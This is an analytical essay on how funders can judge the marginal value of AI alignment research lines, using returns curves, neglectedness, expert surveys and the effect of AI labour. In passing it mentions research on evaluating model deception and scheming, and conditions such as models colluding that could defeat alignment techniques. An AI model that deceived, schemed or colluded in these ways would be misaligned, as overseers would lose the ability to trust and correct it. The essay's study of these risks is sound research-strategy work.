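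The British government now funds theory too, though mostly outside agent foundations. *Funded projects*, from the research agency ARIA, lists teams working on category theory and formal verification under its Safeguarded AI programme. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* sets out one of the research agendas of the Alignment Project, another government programme. Most of its questions are about how neural networks train and generalise. One question, closer to agent foundations, is about proving guarantees for agents that could run on real hardware, not only for idealised ones.

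### Too few people, or a hopeless problem

A reader of MIRI's update gave the best argument that agent foundations has yet to reach critical mass. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed absolute rest. Progress can seem impossible when everyone has the wrong concepts, then come suddenly, as it did with Einstein.

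Those examples are all problems that people eventually solved, so we can't use them to estimate how often stuck fields recover. Size alone is also a weak explanation, since Kenna and Berche put the critical mass for a university group in pure mathematics at two or fewer. But the reader's argument depends more on variety than on size. If that argument is right, ten new researchers trained by the existing ones would add much less than ten who started from different ideas.

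The most pessimistic view is that this line of research is unproductive. The same update says that progress has been small compared with what the problem requires, including at MIRI. It also says Soares and Yudkowsky think people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human thinking. On that view, funding more researchers of the usual kind would achieve very little.

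This judgement applies to alignment research in general, so it gives a funder no reason to prefer another line of research to agent foundations. Logical induction also shows that agent foundations can answer at least one old question. It doesn't show that such answers make AI systems safer, since research could produce new mathematics without contributing to safety.

### Starved of support

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argues that researchers drift towards easy problems whether or not those are the important ones. He imagines two newcomers, each with a few months of funding. Alice works on how to find out what a model really knows, comes to understand why that is hard, gets nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small, tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying, even though it is hard to measure whether his work has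 made anyone safer.

Wentworth thinks newcomers also glimpse the real difficulty, see nowhere to start, and turn back to something easier within seconds. In his experience, people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc can see where to start. He would recruit more of them and give them a community largely separate from the existing field.

His complaint covers most alignment research, and he doesn't think only theorists make progress on the hard problems. He also concedes that, under his selection model, the easy problems might be the right ones to work on. The larger weakness is that Alice would leave a hopeless problem for the same reasons she would leave a hard but soluble one, so a funder can't infer from her departure which kind of problem she left.

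In a critical review posted under the essay, the reviewer argues that much of what Wentworth condemns is sensible prioritisation by tractability. Bob's own subject gives this argument some support. Researchers started with a tractable problem, running experiments on debate, and this led them to the hard problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues then produced a partial theoretical answer.

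More direct evidence of a funding shortage comes from *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, published in August 2024. In it, Abram Demski, a member of the disbanded team, reported that he had been out of work for over a month and had not secured a grant. MIRI's decision process, and then applications for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year. He had opened an account for public donations. His case shows that someone willing to continue the work had trouble funding it, though one case doesn't establish a lasting shortage.

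MIRI's pessimism may also have contributed to the decline by discouraging others. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* thinks that when the pioneer of agent foundations in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that all such approaches were doomed.

### Overtaken by work on actual models

When MIRI took up agent foundations, nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so it made sense to study agents in general. Researchers can now experiment on capable models. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has been empirical, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and that alignment will probably go the same way. It criticizes Paul Christiano's attempt to find mathematical arguments about how neural networks behave on these grounds, but the objection applies even more strongly to theory that ignores neural networks.

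The record since then partly supports this. Training methods and experiments produced the improvements in how chat assistants behave. But those methods work best where people can check the results, and agent foundations is mainly about systems that people can't check. Some of its old questions are returning in practical form. UK AISI points out that leading systems already call other models and run code as part of their reasoning, and asks for a formal account of agents that do this.

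### Evidence that would tell these apart

Counting papers can't distinguish between the four explanations. Supporting several independent groups for about five years would be more informative, especially if some came from outside the existing community.

If money was the constraint, results should rise roughly in line with funding, and the people who left should have good projects waiting. A funder could check this cheaply by following up with applicants who narrowly missed a grant. If the line of research is below critical mass, results per person should rise as groups grow, or newcomers should solve problems that stopped earlier groups. If the line is infertile, even well-funded groups with different starting points would get stuck on the same problems, such as reasoning about actions an agent won't take. If experiments have overtaken the theory, researchers would solve some of its problems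 but find that developers had no use for the answers.

More than one explanation may be true. A research agenda can be both underfunded and incapable of yielding useful results, in which case more funding would produce more papers but no more safety. A funder should therefore agree beforehand on a few problems whose solution would matter, and judge the groups by their progress on those problems rather than by how much they publish.

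### Cheap proofs and scarce definitions

Garrabrant and colleagues opened their paper with the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a conjecture mathematicians could only be more or less confident about. By 2026 AI systems were proving major open conjectures, so mathematical work that once took theorists years may come to require little time or effort.

For those theorems, people had agreed long before on what would count as a solution, but agent foundations often lacks such agreement. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that a major obstacle in their subject was that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Much of their achievement was finding a short criterion that implied many of the properties people wanted.

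How much faster proofs would help therefore depends on how much of researchers' time goes into proofs. If the share is 80 per cent, reducing that time to zero would make the research go five times as fast. With a share of 30 per cent, it would go only about 1.4 times as fast.

There is little direct evidence from alignment theory, but it points to the importance of choosing the right definitions. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a logical inductor to trust its later beliefs. The obvious formula would require it to accept any sentence at probability p or higher once it learned that its later self would do so. Self-referential sentences break this requirement, so the researchers replaced it with one in which the inductor gets a slightly blurred version of its later beliefs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues repaired the main theorem of their debate protocol by redefining what makes an argument stable.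 A computer-checked proof can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition, but people still have to decide whether the definition captures what they care about.

AI systems can make that decision easier, though. Researchers test a definition by working out what it implies, and a system that quickly proves or refutes those consequences lets them discard bad definitions sooner. Some open problems also have many possible answers, each of which can be checked exactly. For example, UK AISI asks for a way of describing hypotheses that would let an agent compute its best plan in a reasonable time. AI systems could propose many candidates and check each one. They would have much more trouble defining a deceptive goal, because no calculation shows whether the definition is right.

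All this weakens MIRI's reason for giving up on the team, which was that results would come too late. But AI also speeds up the development of more capable systems, so theorists may have better tools but less time. Easier proofs bring the same progress with less effort. They don't raise the ceiling on the returns curve, but funders would find out sooner how high it is.

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an experiment that has yet to be run. The idea was to take a limited subject, restrict the market to very simple traders, and use standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices. They didn't know whether the result would learn logical patterns well in practice. AI coding agents could now build and test many versions at modest cost. Failure would be little evidence against the theory, but a working version would connect agent foundations to systems people can run.

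## What to treat as one line of research, and when the whole field is the right unit

Whether agent foundations is a small line of research depends on what counts as part of it. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 10 outputs, mostly papers and posts, under agent foundations, and 44 under sparse coding, the branch of interpretability that includes sparse autoencoders. But agent foundations researchers also work on corrigibility, the concepts that different minds share, self-modifying agents and the mathematical theory of learning agents, each of which has its own heading in the review. Including these brings the agent foundations total to 39, though some outputs may appear under more than one heading. A funder could therefore conclude that sparse coding is four times as crowded as agent foundations, or that the two are about equally crowded.

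### The argument for dividing a field

A funder should judge crowding separately for each line of research if money and labour go to particular lines, if lines on the same problem differ in how crowded they are, and if extra resources achieve less in the more crowded ones.

*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (Linsefors and Amber Dawn, 2023) argues for counting the people and dollars that go to a solution, rather than to a problem as 80,000 Hours does. Its best example is nuclear war. Governments and charities spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year trying to prevent it, but very little on foods that people could produce without sunlight, which would save many lives in a nuclear winter.

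Most grants pay for a particular approach, although some spending, such as training new researchers, helps many approaches at once. Crowding also varies widely within alignment. The *Shallow Review* lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, 6 on debate, and 4 on weak-to-strong generalization.

The premise that crowding lowers the value of the next dollar is weaker because, as Oesterheld argues, the effect depends on the scale and shape of each returns curve. Forty-four papers may be very few if a problem needs a thousand, and six may be plenty if it needs only ten. In Donny Feng's example, the usual reasoning about neglectedness favours less popular technologies such as geothermal energy over solar power, but more investment in solar makes it cheaper and speeds its adoption worldwide. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues more generally that diminishing returns do not guarantee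 a higher marginal value in neglected areas.

People may also have good reasons for neglecting an approach. DirectedEvolution, a biotechnology researcher who commented on Linsefors and Amber Dawn's post, described a company that makes sensors from aptamers, which recognise particular molecules. The company has almost no competitors that use aptamers, but many that sell laboratory tests. Debate is in a similar position because it competes with every other way of checking a model's work.

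Neglect is also easy to misjudge from outside. Linsefors and Amber Dawn thought few organisations were working to preserve rainforests to fight climate change. Another commenter, jackva, replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as such natural solutions. The crowding of an approach is still better evidence than the crowding of its field, but when few people work on an approach, a funder also needs to know why.

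### Units so small that everything looks neglected

The obvious objection to dividing a field is that the division can continue indefinitely. Linsefors and Amber Dawn say there is "something fractal" about problems and solutions, because every solution raises the further problem of how to carry it out. In reply to their post, Ben Todd gave an example that narrows from international development to global health, malaria, malaria nets and finally nets in a single village. Alignment might be narrowed in the same way to a new autoencoder design that nobody has ever funded. That design would count as completely neglected if we measured only past spending, whether or not it was worth funding.

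Some of this apparent neglect comes from an arithmetic mistake. In rough estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, people often take the importance of a broad problem but count only the investment in a narrow part of it (Lizka, 2025, *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*). Suppose a problem is worth 100 points and has received 10 units of effort, spread equally over ten approaches that could each contribute 10 points. Under logarithmic returns, the value of the next unit is proportional to worth divided by past effort. That is 100/10 for the whole problem and 10/1 for each approach, so dividing the problem doesn't change the result. Someone who credits one approach with the full 100 points gets 100/1, which is ten times too high.

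Broad units can be misused in the opposite way, by inflating a project's importance. Lizka imagines a project to vaccinate 100 people, which its supporters redefine to include 100,000 more in a war zone. Its importance rises about a thousandfold, while past spending hardly changes. By a common rule of thumb, tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100, so the project now looks at least ten times as good, although the money would still vaccinate the same 100 people. The same mistake is easy to make with "alignment", which includes supervising systems far beyond human ability. That problem is enormously important and possibly intractable, but a grant to the field may pay for another set of human comparisons.

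Consistent boundaries don't help with the smallest units, because the formula doesn't work for a project with no past effort. Earlier autoencoder designs have already achieved much of what the new one could contribute, so it isn't really a fresh start.

*Everything is neglected* objects that any cause looks underfunded when compared with something that gets enough money, such as ice cream, on which Americans alone spend $15 billion a year. It proposes comparing a cause only with alternatives the donor might support. That rules out ice cream, but the donor still has to decide how broadly to define the alternatives.

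### Seventy agendas without natural boundaries

The *Shallow Review* had to decide about 70 times what to treat as one agenda. Its *Methodology* page says the work in an agenda may share similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The review split and merged many agendas along the way. It also tried using AI to derive the categories from the papers, but the results weren't very good.

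The categories also change from year to year. The main division in 2024 was between controlling models and understanding them, while in 2025 it was between black-box methods and methods that look inside the model. The reviewers describe their scheme as specific to that year. Their list grew from about 300 links to about 800, partly because they searched harder, so a longer list for one agenda doesn't show a funder that the agenda grew.

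Fourteen of the 2025 headings cover interpretability, and together they list 202 outputs, ignoring possible overlaps. A project on sparse autoencoders can be counted in a group of 44 outputs or in the full group of 202, and both groupings are reasonable.

Todd describes causes as clusters of solutions and says people should draw them to suit the decision at hand. 80,000 Hours chooses clusters that help with career planning, while Open Philanthropy chose ones in which its grantmakers could specialise. GiveWell (2013), a charity evaluator, similarly began by looking for the best charities, then the best projects, and finally settled on causes. It defined a cause as a set of problems or opportunities that require overlapping knowledge to evaluate and whose workers are likely to interact.

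GiveWell changed its unit because it found projects very hard to judge in isolation. It already knew the work of the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, but still had to survey other funders to get even a basic sense of the organisation's situation. In unfamiliar areas, its opinions of a project changed rapidly as it learned more. It also concluded that a cause with no projects ready for funding may still have room for more money, since a funder may have to commit to the cause before good projects appear. A unit therefore has to be wide enough to include a project's rivals, its other funders and earlier attempts at the same thing.

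### A stopping rule

One way to set a lower limit on the size of a unit is to divide the field until the people and money inside each unit could move between tasks with little loss. If a researcher loses a share c of their output by changing tasks, the change is worthwhile when the new task is more than 1/(1 − c) times as valuable. If the loss is 10 per cent, people who respond to such differences will keep the marginal values of tasks within about 11 per cent of one another, and a single estimate describes the whole unit well. If it is 50 per cent, one task can stay twice as valuable as another.

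*The pivot penalty in research* (2025), by Hill, Yin and colleagues, measured how far scientists and inventors moved from their previous work. Nature Asia (2025) gives the main sample as 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million American patents. The further researchers moved, the fewer citations their new papers received and the less likely those papers were to be among the most cited 5 per cent. The same pattern appeared during the Covid-19 pandemic. Papers on the disease had more impact than usual because so many people wanted the information, but much less when the researchers came from distant fields.

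*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation is associated with about 25 per cent more citations per paper, and that the benefit shrinks with experience. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive scientists change topics less than average in the first twelve years of their careers and more than average later. Early switchers may be leaving topics that were going badly, so switching may not be what lowers their output. All three studies rely largely on papers, patents and citations, which are weak evidence about safety.

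The rule gives sensible but slightly surprising units when applied to alignment. Interpretability researchers have moved from sparse autoencoders to written explanations of activations within a year, so for them interpretability is probably one unit, even though some of its methods have fared much better than others. Agent foundations is a separate unit, because few people who prove theorems about idealised agents could quickly start running experiments on large models. The rule splits scalable oversight, because the theory of debate requires knowledge of computational complexity, while experiments with critics require much the same skills as preference learning. Jan Leike, for example, has worked on both critics and preference learning.

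The right unit can differ for funding and for people. A team with an unrestricted grant can drop a disappointing method at once, but a grant for one autoencoder design depends on that design. The right unit also depends on time. Someone with 5, 10 or 20 years to retrain can treat much of alignment as a single unit, while a funder making a one-year grant cannot. Todd thinks particular solutions are usually too narrow a target for a career plan of that length, because the best ones will change.

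The rule has two weaknesses. The penalty in Hill and colleagues' data grows with distance, so a funder has to choose how large a penalty counts as small. People may also stay where they are when moving would be easy and useful. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes research gathering in a few small clusters, and quotes academics who joked that mechanistic interpretability attracts people because students need advisers, funders need grant recipients and "there is free pizza". Where such incentives keep people in place, marginal values can differ widely within a unit, and a funder should look more closely than the rule requires.

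### Decisions about the whole field

A donor deciding between AI safety and global health needs to judge each field as a whole. The choice of field can also matter more than the choice within it. Carl Shulman, replying under Linsefors and Amber Dawn's post, cited estimates that giving cash to the world's poorest people does about 100 times as much good as spending it in a rich country, and that malaria nets do at least 1,000 times as much. Helping the poorest accounts for the factor of 100, and choosing nets over cash adds roughly another factor of 10.

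The right figure for such a donor is the average of the lines' marginal values, weighted by where the money will go. In the invented field with easy, medium and hard lines at 50 units each, a fund that splits its money equally adds 1.13 points per unit, while one that puts 80 per cent into the medium line and 10 per cent into each of the others adds 2.09. The donor can let the fund's managers divide the money, but has to know whether they do it well. Lizka similarly argues that for any bundle of problems, random allocation produces noticeably less progress than the best allocation. If the donor knows that the money will all go to one line, only that line's marginal value matters.

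The case for judging the field as a whole is stronger when lines of research share inputs. MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, received about 20 times as many applications in late 2025 as three years earlier, and Transformer reports that the programme's admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. Its graduates could enter several lines of research, so no single line's curve shows the value of adding another place. Mentors can be scarce across the whole field, and so can computing power, at least for universities, which can't match companies' spending on it.

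Academic standing is another shared input. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". A change in that attitude makes recruiting easier for every line, though the lines don't benefit equally from every shared input. Agent foundations, for example, needs very little computing power, so it benefits less than other lines from having more.

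Spending on shared inputs may need its own returns curve. Lizka suggests judging work that helps a whole area as a separate problem, which would put training programmes alongside the five lines. Their value would still depend on which lines their graduates join. If most of the mentors work on interpretability, a larger programme will mainly produce more interpretability researchers.

The irregularities of individual lines also average out when a field contains enough of them. About 70 agendas fit the assumptions behind the law of logarithmic returns better than five large lines do. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* quotes Open Philanthropy as treating returns to grantmaking as "logarithmic by default". This is a reasonable starting assumption for a donor who knows nothing about the lines and will support many of them, but it would not help a donor choose among them.

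### When one line needs another

So far we have assumed that each line contributes to safety independently. But a developer may need both to detect that a model is misaligned and to correct it. Suppose detection is at 60 points out of 100, correction is at 20, and safety equals the lower score. A unit of effort adds 1 point to detection or half a point to correction. The table shows the effect of 40 units of effort.

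| Where the money goes | Detection | Correction | Gain in the sum | Gain in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to detection | 100 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Half to each | 80 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| All to correction | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The sum ranks the three plans in exactly the wrong order. Separate curves also mislead, because detection has the steeper slope and so looks like the better investment. If funders followed either measure, detection would keep improving while safety stayed at 20. Someone who measured only safety would conclude that the field was saturated, even though every unit moved to correction would add half a point to safety.

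The best plan also changes after 80 units have gone to correction, because both lines then stand at 60. After that, each point of safety requires 1 unit for detection and 2 for correction. Each unit therefore adds a third of a point, and two-thirds of the money should go to correction, where progress is slower.

*A formalization of negelectness and it's implications* identifies the assumption that fails here. The usual view allows for diminishing returns within each area, but assumes that each area's results are worth about the same regardless of progress in the others. *Against neglectedness* likewise holds that the neglectedness heuristic doesn't apply where work does little good until it is all combined at the end.

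Real lines of research rarely depend on each other so strictly. Detection is useful even without correction, because a developer can withhold a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A milder version multiplies the two levels, so safety equals detection × correction / 100. With detection at 60 and correction at 20, a unit spent on correction still adds more safety (0.3 points) than a unit spent on detection (0.2 points), although both improve it.

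Lines can also serve as backups for one another. Progress on one then makes improving the other less valuable, rather than more valuable as it would if both were necessary. Suppose two independent safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, so that both fail together 1 per cent of the time. Halving the first one's failure rate cuts the joint failure rate by half a percentage point. If the second safeguard failed 50 per cent of the time, the same improvement would cut it by 2.5 points.

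In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examine whether seven alignment techniques could compensate for each other's failures. They consider seven conditions that might defeat the techniques, such as models colluding or evaluation being no easier than doing the task. They judge that five of the conditions could defeat reinforcement learning from human feedback and that the same five could defeat weak-to-strong generalization, so combining the two protects against none of them. They judge debate vulnerable to five conditions as well, but adding representation engineering, which finds and alters the directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, protects against four of those. The remaining condition is that a model behaves well in training but generalizes wrongly to new situations.

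Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and nobody knows yet whether debate will work as part of the way companies train their models. If they are roughly right, a funder may do better to support a less reliable method that fails in different circumstances than a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of methods already in use. Their grouping doesn't match the five lines, because weak-to-strong generalization and debate both belong to scalable oversight, but weak-to-strong generalization shares more weaknesses with preference learning than with debate.

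The same line of research can be a backup for another line in one project and a necessary complement to it in a different one. Interpretability is a backup for evaluations when it reveals a hidden motive they might have missed, and better evaluations then make it less valuable. But when researchers use it to trace a fault that people have already noticed, as they did with Claude Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language, better evaluations make it more valuable because they find more faults to trace.

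## How to judge the position of one line

After choosing what to treat as one line, a funder can estimate its position by fitting a logistic curve to its history. This works worst in the early years, when an estimate would be most useful.

### Why curve fitting fails early

At first, the logistic curve P(x) = L / (1 + e^(−r(x − m))) closely follows the exponential E(x) = Le^(r(x − m)). Dividing one by the other gives

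P/E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x − m))) = 1 − P/L,

(E − P)/E = P/L.

A logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling is exactly 10 per cent below the exponential it follows early on. The noise in keyword counts is larger than that gap. Dropping one word from the search for interpretability papers cut the count severalfold, and chance alone could easily move the 2021 count of 69 papers by 12 per cent.

The gap between the exponential and the logistic curve is even harder to see in practice because nobody knows the right exponential in advance. An exponential fitted to growth from 1 to 10 per cent of the ceiling can stay within about 1.3 per cent of the logistic curve over that whole range.

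Estimates of the ceiling are no better. The growth rate is r(1 − P/L), so when the present level P is a tenth of the ceiling L, growth has slowed to 90 per cent of its original rate. If that estimate could be off by ten percentage points either way, the ceiling could be anywhere from five times the present level to infinity. Fits improve later, and at the inflection point the exponential is twice as high as the logistic curve, but by then the period of increasing returns is over.

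Even a good fit can't predict a new method. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the models' log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A line fitted to the more than three years of steady data before the change would have underestimated the rate of decline over the next few months by a factor of about seven. These figures measure capability, but a new alignment method could break a trend just as suddenly.

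### Naming the problem and adding up the effort

A judgement is more reliable when it starts with a specific problem and a way to measure progress on it. "Interpretability" is too vague to measure, but progress on "finding a hidden motive without seeing the training data" could be measured by the share of attempts that succeed.

The choice of problem can mislead because people tend to redefine problems so that they look mostly unsolved. A reader of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* pointed out that hardly anyone thinks of ending undernourishment as more than 90 per cent done, although more than 90 per cent of people are adequately nourished. A measure can also improve while the original problem does not, so it helps to have a second measure that researchers haven't been trying to raise.

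The next step is to estimate how much effort has gone into the problem, including work that companies never publish. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026. That was the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked, and a list of grants would not include it. But OpenAI calls the tally a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, not a full count of their time, and attributes the rise partly to new hires and staff transfers and partly to the aftermath of a security incident in July.

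Unpublished work can make a line look less developed than it is. Suppose returns are logarithmic and companies have privately done three times as much work as has been published. The true total is then four times the public one, so the next unit of effort adds a quarter of what it would if the public total were complete. But outsiders who can't read the companies' results may have to repeat the work, so the public total is closer to the right figure for them.

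### The cost of comparable results

The returns curve is probably steepening if similar results take less effort over time, and probably flattening if they take more. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of the ceiling. In the invented medium line, another point of progress takes about 1.1 units of effort at 10 points, 0.4 at 50 and 1.1 again at 90.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* applies this reasoning to mathematics. The number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially, while the percentage of conjectures they prove each year has stayed roughly constant. The same yearly progress has therefore taken more and more people, as expected if returns are logarithmic.

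Costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to the line, such as cheaper computing or better open models. Comparing the line's costs with those of ordinary machine-learning research over the same years removes some of this effect. Papers also rarely report the cost of failed attempts, so a line whose attempts now fail more often can still look cheap.

### Baselines, failures, departures and use

A new method that can't beat a simple one adds little. Kantamneni and colleagues have a good test of this, called the "quiver of arrows". They start with the methods a researcher already has, pick the best one for each task using one set of data, and score it on another. Then they add the new method and repeat the test. Any improvement in the score measures what the new method adds to the existing ones.

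The test can be unfair to a method that nobody has had time to refine. It can also fail to measure the usefulness of a method meant to find things researchers haven't thought to look for.

A shortage of published failures may mean that a method works or that few people have tested it properly. When Kantamneni and colleagues wrote their paper in February 2025, they knew of only two others showing that sparse autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task, despite a large literature on the method. A single failure is also ambiguous, since it may come from a fixable flaw.

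Experienced researchers often notice that a line has stalled before anyone publishes evidence of it, so their departures are informative. But people also leave for better pay, because a respected colleague has lost hope, or because another topic has become more exciting. A funder can ask where they went and whether they would return if they had the money.

When a developer relies on a result to train a model or delay a release, the research has clearly had some value. Such use is weaker evidence of how much another researcher would add. A finished method may be used everywhere while further work on it achieves almost nothing, and a line of research in its set-up phase will have no users.

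### The next 10 researchers and the next 100

People who work on a line can also describe what they would do with 10 more researchers, and with 100. If they have good projects for 10 but not for 100, a small grant may be useful, but a large one would hit diminishing returns. If they have little use for 10 but a concrete plan for 100, the line may have high set-up costs.

A reader of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of a Covid-19 vaccine. Raising total spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have noticeably improved the chance of vaccinating the world, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Another reader looked into adapting to extreme heat and could not find any organisation to fund.

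If nobody can say what either group would do, the line may have no plan of attack. The post quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said physicists at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to begin.

People who may receive the money are likely to answer these questions too optimistically. A useful check is to ask which projects they would drop if they lost 10 researchers, because those projects are probably close in value to the next ones they would add.

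When the answers are inconclusive, the post suggests starting from the assumption that doubling the resources spent on a problem gives about a 10 per cent chance of solving it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance. Few solvable problems are that intractable, so a claim that one line is 100 times less tractable than another needs strong evidence. One reader called the logarithmic model behind this assumption "essentially an ignorance prior", which means that whatever a funder learns about a particular line should override it.

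### Asking specialists to rate research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has tried to collect such judgements systematically. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people did so, about a tenth of those invited.

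Respondents used a five-point scale to rate how much they agreed with two statements about each area. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings for each statement.

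| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Importance ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Evaluating deception, scheming and related behaviour | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 8 |
| 14 | Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 10 |
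| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 7 |
| 63 | Recursive reward modelling | 3.22 | 3.13 | 10.07 | 9 |
| 69 | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 10 |

The two interpretability areas are 47 places apart, which is another reason not to give interpretability a single position. But the numbers are too small for the exact ranks to mean much. Raters disagreed about feature and circuit analysis more than about almost any other area. If we treat the two groups of raters as independent, the gap between the interpretability areas is less than 1.4 standard errors on each question, so it could easily be chance.

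The tractability question comes fairly close to measuring marginal value because it is about extra money. But it records how strongly people agree that the money would bring significant progress, not how much progress they expect. The importance question is about solving the entire area, which $10 million would rarely do. Multiplying the answers therefore assigns a partial advance some of the value of a complete solution, and favours broadly defined areas.

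The survey also asked about only one size of investment, $10 million. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, scored 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability. The lower score could mean that the problem is nearly hopeless, or that $10 million would barely cover the set-up costs. O'Brien and colleagues think that areas like this probably need larger programmes lasting several years. Asking the same people about $1 million and $100 million would have provided some evidence about which explanation is right.

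Most of the people invited had written important papers in these areas, and respondents chose which areas to rate. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign of broad optimism, but we would also expect it if people favoured their own research. The survey was anonymous, so they could not check whether this had happened. IAPS has since cited the survey in its advice on the American government's 2025 plan for AI research, so ratings from a few people per area could influence public spending.

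Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* ranks importance and cost-effectiveness separately, which avoids the problem of multiplying scores. The most cost-effective priorities are shared resources such as assessment protocols, while the most important ones tend to need governments or large institutions, and many of these are among the hardest to carry out. Separate rankings are more useful to a small funder, who may be unable to act on the most important priorities.

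### AI labour and the effort axis

AI agents complicate any measure of effort, because they are much better at some research tasks than at others. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents succeeded without human help 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent at writing code that serves models. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone.

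Counting an agent's day as equal to a person's would greatly overstate effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. Adding the two would make the organisation's effort look about four times as large as its human work alone. But high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output, and more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

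Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, provides a better way to convert AI labour into effort. Let γ be the share of research tasks that AI can do, and C the number of times more work it does per dollar than people on those tasks. Jones's main result implies that AI multiplies progress per dollar by

S = 1 / (γC^(−s) + 1 − γ)^(1/s),

where s is between 0 and 1 and measures how badly a weak task holds back the rest. At s = 1, every task is needed in a fixed proportion. If AI does half the tasks at a hundredth of the human cost, S is then only about 2. At s = 0.5, where more work on one task can partly make up for less on another, S is about 3.3. Even if AI did its half of the tasks for nothing, S would be only 2 in the stricter case and 4 in the other.

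The model also allows a rough check using only a line's budget. If AI accounts for 30 per cent of a line's spending, a 10 per cent improvement at the tasks it already does speeds up progress by about 3 per cent. Lines that are mostly training runs and small coding jobs should gain more than those where people spend most of their time deciding what to study.

The same speed-up can help one line far more than another. Suppose AI triples what each dollar buys in two copies of the invented medium line, one with 20 units of past effort and the other with 80. Without the speed-up, 10 more units of money would add about 7 points to the first and 3 to the second. With it, the same money would add about 45 and 4.5. A line that was too expensive to get through its set-up phase in 2024 may therefore be worth reconsidering.

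OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects these tasks to become the main bottlenecks. If so, the value of funding another researcher will depend increasingly on whether that person can do them.

### Sparse autoencoders or probes in early 2025

Suppose a funder had money for one more interpretability researcher at the end of March 2025 and had to choose between sparse autoencoders and linear probes, using only what was public by then.

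The two methods do different jobs, so the problem should be defined more narrowly. A sensible measure for detecting something researchers can already label is the chance that a detector scores a real case higher than a harmless one on unfamiliar data. There was no standard measure for discovering something nobody has thought to look for. The funder should therefore have been cautious about dismissing autoencoders, whose main attraction was discovery.

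Autoencoders had clearly received a lot of effort, though nobody had added it up. Two papers in 2023 had led to many new designs, training methods and benchmarks, and researchers had released large collections of trained autoencoders for two families of models. Smith and colleagues wrote that they and much of the interpretability community had invested heavily in the method. Companies' private work would have added to the total. Probes were an older technique and took far fewer resources.

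Comparing the effort needed for each advance over time would have given a misleading answer. Newer autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features, so by that measure research was still making progress. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warned that this measure might be a poor guide to practical usefulness. Practical tasks had no series of comparable results long enough to show a trend.

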